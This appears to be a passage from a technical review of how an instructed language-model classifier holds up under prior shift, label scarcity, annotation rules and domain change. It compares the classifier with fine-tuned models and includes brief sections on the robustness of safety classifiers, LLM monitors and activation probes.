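Correcting for prior shift with the expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure requires a source prior. For DeBERTa, this is the class proportions in its training data. The researchers knew of no training data for Jev on these tasks, so they used the model's average prediction on a set of source examples, which requires no labels. They call this the implicit prior. If the model is calibrated, the implicit prior equals the true class proportions.

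Jev's implicit prior was often far from the true class proportions. On financial sentiment, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. Starting EM from the true proportions would cause it to treat the model's bias as a shift. For this reason, Alexandari and colleagues recommended starting from the average of a classifier's own probabilities.

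The results fit this argument. In a follow-up check on financial sentiment, Jev's calibration error under shift was 10.7% without correction, 8.9% after EM with the implicit prior, and 17.2% after EM with the true prior. In the main test, EM with the implicit prior lowered the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no significant effect on the other three tasks.

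The correction removes only a small part of the error because the shift doesn't cause most of it. Even on the original hate speech data, Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the examples and right about only 67.4% of those. Averaged over many shifts, EM alone lowered the calibration error on the hate speech data from 27.1% to 25.4%. Calibrating Jev on labelled examples before applying EM lowered it to 7.1%.

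### How much moderate shift mattered

Moderate prior shift affected Jev and DeBERTa similarly. In the main test, which used 50 random sets of class proportions, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, by 1.7 percentage points. That result is fragile because the researchers had used the same test data in earlier checks, and the difference shrank to 0.4 points when they averaged over 2,000 sets of proportions. Across those 2,000 sets, the difference was at most about one point on any task.

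Stronger shifts widened the gap. On hate speech, for example, Jev's error rose by 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.7. But a simple classifier trained on word counts degraded more than Jev on two of the five tasks, so the results don't show that instructed classifiers are generally more fragile than trained ones.

The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of Jev's answers and measured the error rate among the accepted answers. Moderate shifts hardly changed this rate on average, but one raised it by 22 points on hate speech. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would want to recheck its threshold after a large change in its mail.

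Like the earlier image experiments, these tests kept p(x|y) fixed, so they don't show how well Jev would perform on new topics or wording, the kinds of shift on which Shen and colleagues' detectors failed.

### How many labels a trained classifier needs

Iqbal and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on smaller numbers of labels to see how many it would need to overtake Jev. They did the same with Qwen3.5-4B, an open instruction-following language model, using a low-rank adapter. The scores below are macro-averaged F1, which balances missed examples against false alarms.

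| Task | Classes | Jev, no labels | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question type | 6 | 92.2% | 97.1% | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Intent (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8% | 93.9% | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Intent (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8% | 98.0% | More than 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

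DeBERTa needed more labels on the tasks with more classes, partly because a fixed number of labels gives fewer examples of each class. Jev's performance on the intent tasks also left less room for improvement. Qwen's lead on CLINC150 was marginal, and it disappeared when the researchers used only the budgeted labels to choose between versions of the model.

The intent scores overstate how well every system performs, because each question offered about 20 options that always included the right one. When a separate program chose the options, it sometimes left out the right answer. In those cases, the generative language models were still 70–84% confident on average, compared with 42–51% for DeBERTa. This resembles the earlier example of a company that starts to receive job applications its classifier has no category for.

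All of these label counts are for training and test examples that come from the same population. An engineer whose only labels come from a different population might need many more of them, or might get better results without them.

### Labels that mean more than their names

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) also tested Jev, using tasks from published language research, and compared its scores with those of each paper's own method. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all eight where the published method was not trained on the paper's labels, but on only four of the 38 where that method was.

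The most common reason identified for a lower score was an annotation rule that the label's name does not mention. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Jev's p(y|x) therefore differs from the annotators', and correcting for class proportions cannot remove the difference.

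Stating such rules in the instruction raised scores by 2.5 points on average. A more extensive search for better questions, using 500 training labels plus some for validation, closed a median of 72% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Fine-tuning a model like RoBERTa or DeBERTa on the same labels closed 59%, and training a low-rank adapter for a much larger open model closed 97%. These figures come from 13 tests. The researchers chose eight because unstated rules seemed to cause large gaps in them. They selected the other five by a fixed rule, and the medians on those five were nearly the same (72%, 58% and 100%).

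Other comparisons suggest that how much labels help depends on the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most instructed models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most instructed ones on genre and topic, where the categories follow specific guidelines. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), two models trained on CLINC150 scored 82.8% on it, while two leading models without its labels scored 82.1%. This small difference is consistent with Iqbal and colleagues' result on the same data.

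Learning an annotation rule helps only if the target data were labeled by the same rule. Most of the published methods were trained and tested on labels from the same collection, so part of their advantage over Jev might disappear with labels from other annotators.

### Labels from another domain

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested this more directly with language models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters raised the correlation between its English grades and the reference grades from 0.803 to 0.900 on data like the training data, but lowered it from 0.594 to 0.440 on a different benchmark. With each round of training, the model gave the top grade more often.

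By the same measure, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters improved on both benchmarks, but it still did worse than the large instructed model on the new one. The harm from fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on how much the model could already do. People graded the new benchmark, while a language model graded the training data, so the standard for a good answer may have changed along with the questions.

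*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) similarly concludes that when all the available labels for detecting emotions in text come from another domain, an instructed classifier may work better than one fine-tuned on those labels.

### Safety classifiers across policies and data sets

When a company changes its policy on harmful content, the right answer for a safety classifier can change for the same input. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives an extreme example of this concept shift, with images instead of text. A model fine-tuned on one of five policies learned to call every image safe and scored 0% on the other four.

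A language model that classifies texts according to a written instruction could in principle follow a new policy as soon as someone rewrites the instruction. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, examined whether models keep this ability after training on many classification tasks, each with its own instruction. The training improved performance on unseen tasks in related domains, but the trained models sometimes failed to follow an entirely new instruction when the texts came from a familiar domain. Mixing in general instruction-following training reduced this problem.

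Validation scores can also favor a safety classifier that does worse on new data. *Baszta* (2026) reports two changes to the design or training of a Polish safety classifier that improved its validation score. Both changes lowered its score on out-of-distribution data and made its probabilities less well calibrated.

The ranking of safety classifiers also changed with the share of harmful messages. *Baszta* compares results from real traffic that was about 97% harmless with results from test sets that were 44% or 100% harmful. Two invented filters show how the order can reverse:

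| Filter | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | F1 when 44% are harmful | F1 when 3% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95% | 5% | 94% | 53% |
| Narrow | 70% | 0.5% | 82% | 75% |

When 3% of messages are harmful, 63% of the messages the broad filter flags are harmless. These false alarms could not occur on a test set with no harmless messages.

### Probes on a model's activations

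A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. Researchers have used probes to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes fail when statements are changed in simple ways, such as by negation. The probes may have learned features that merely accompanied truth in their training data.

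*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that estimate how well a writer knows a language. Their performance fell by 37.9% on new collections of writing, which the paper attributes to shortcuts such as language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes for Google's Gemini models performed poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

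A probe can fail even when the information it needs is still in the activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They transferred poorly between data sets, especially when the task changed or the answers were long. But probes trained separately on each data set still worked well, which suggests that the link between the activations and correctness had changed. An engineer with labelled answers from the new data set could therefore train a new probe without changing the language model.
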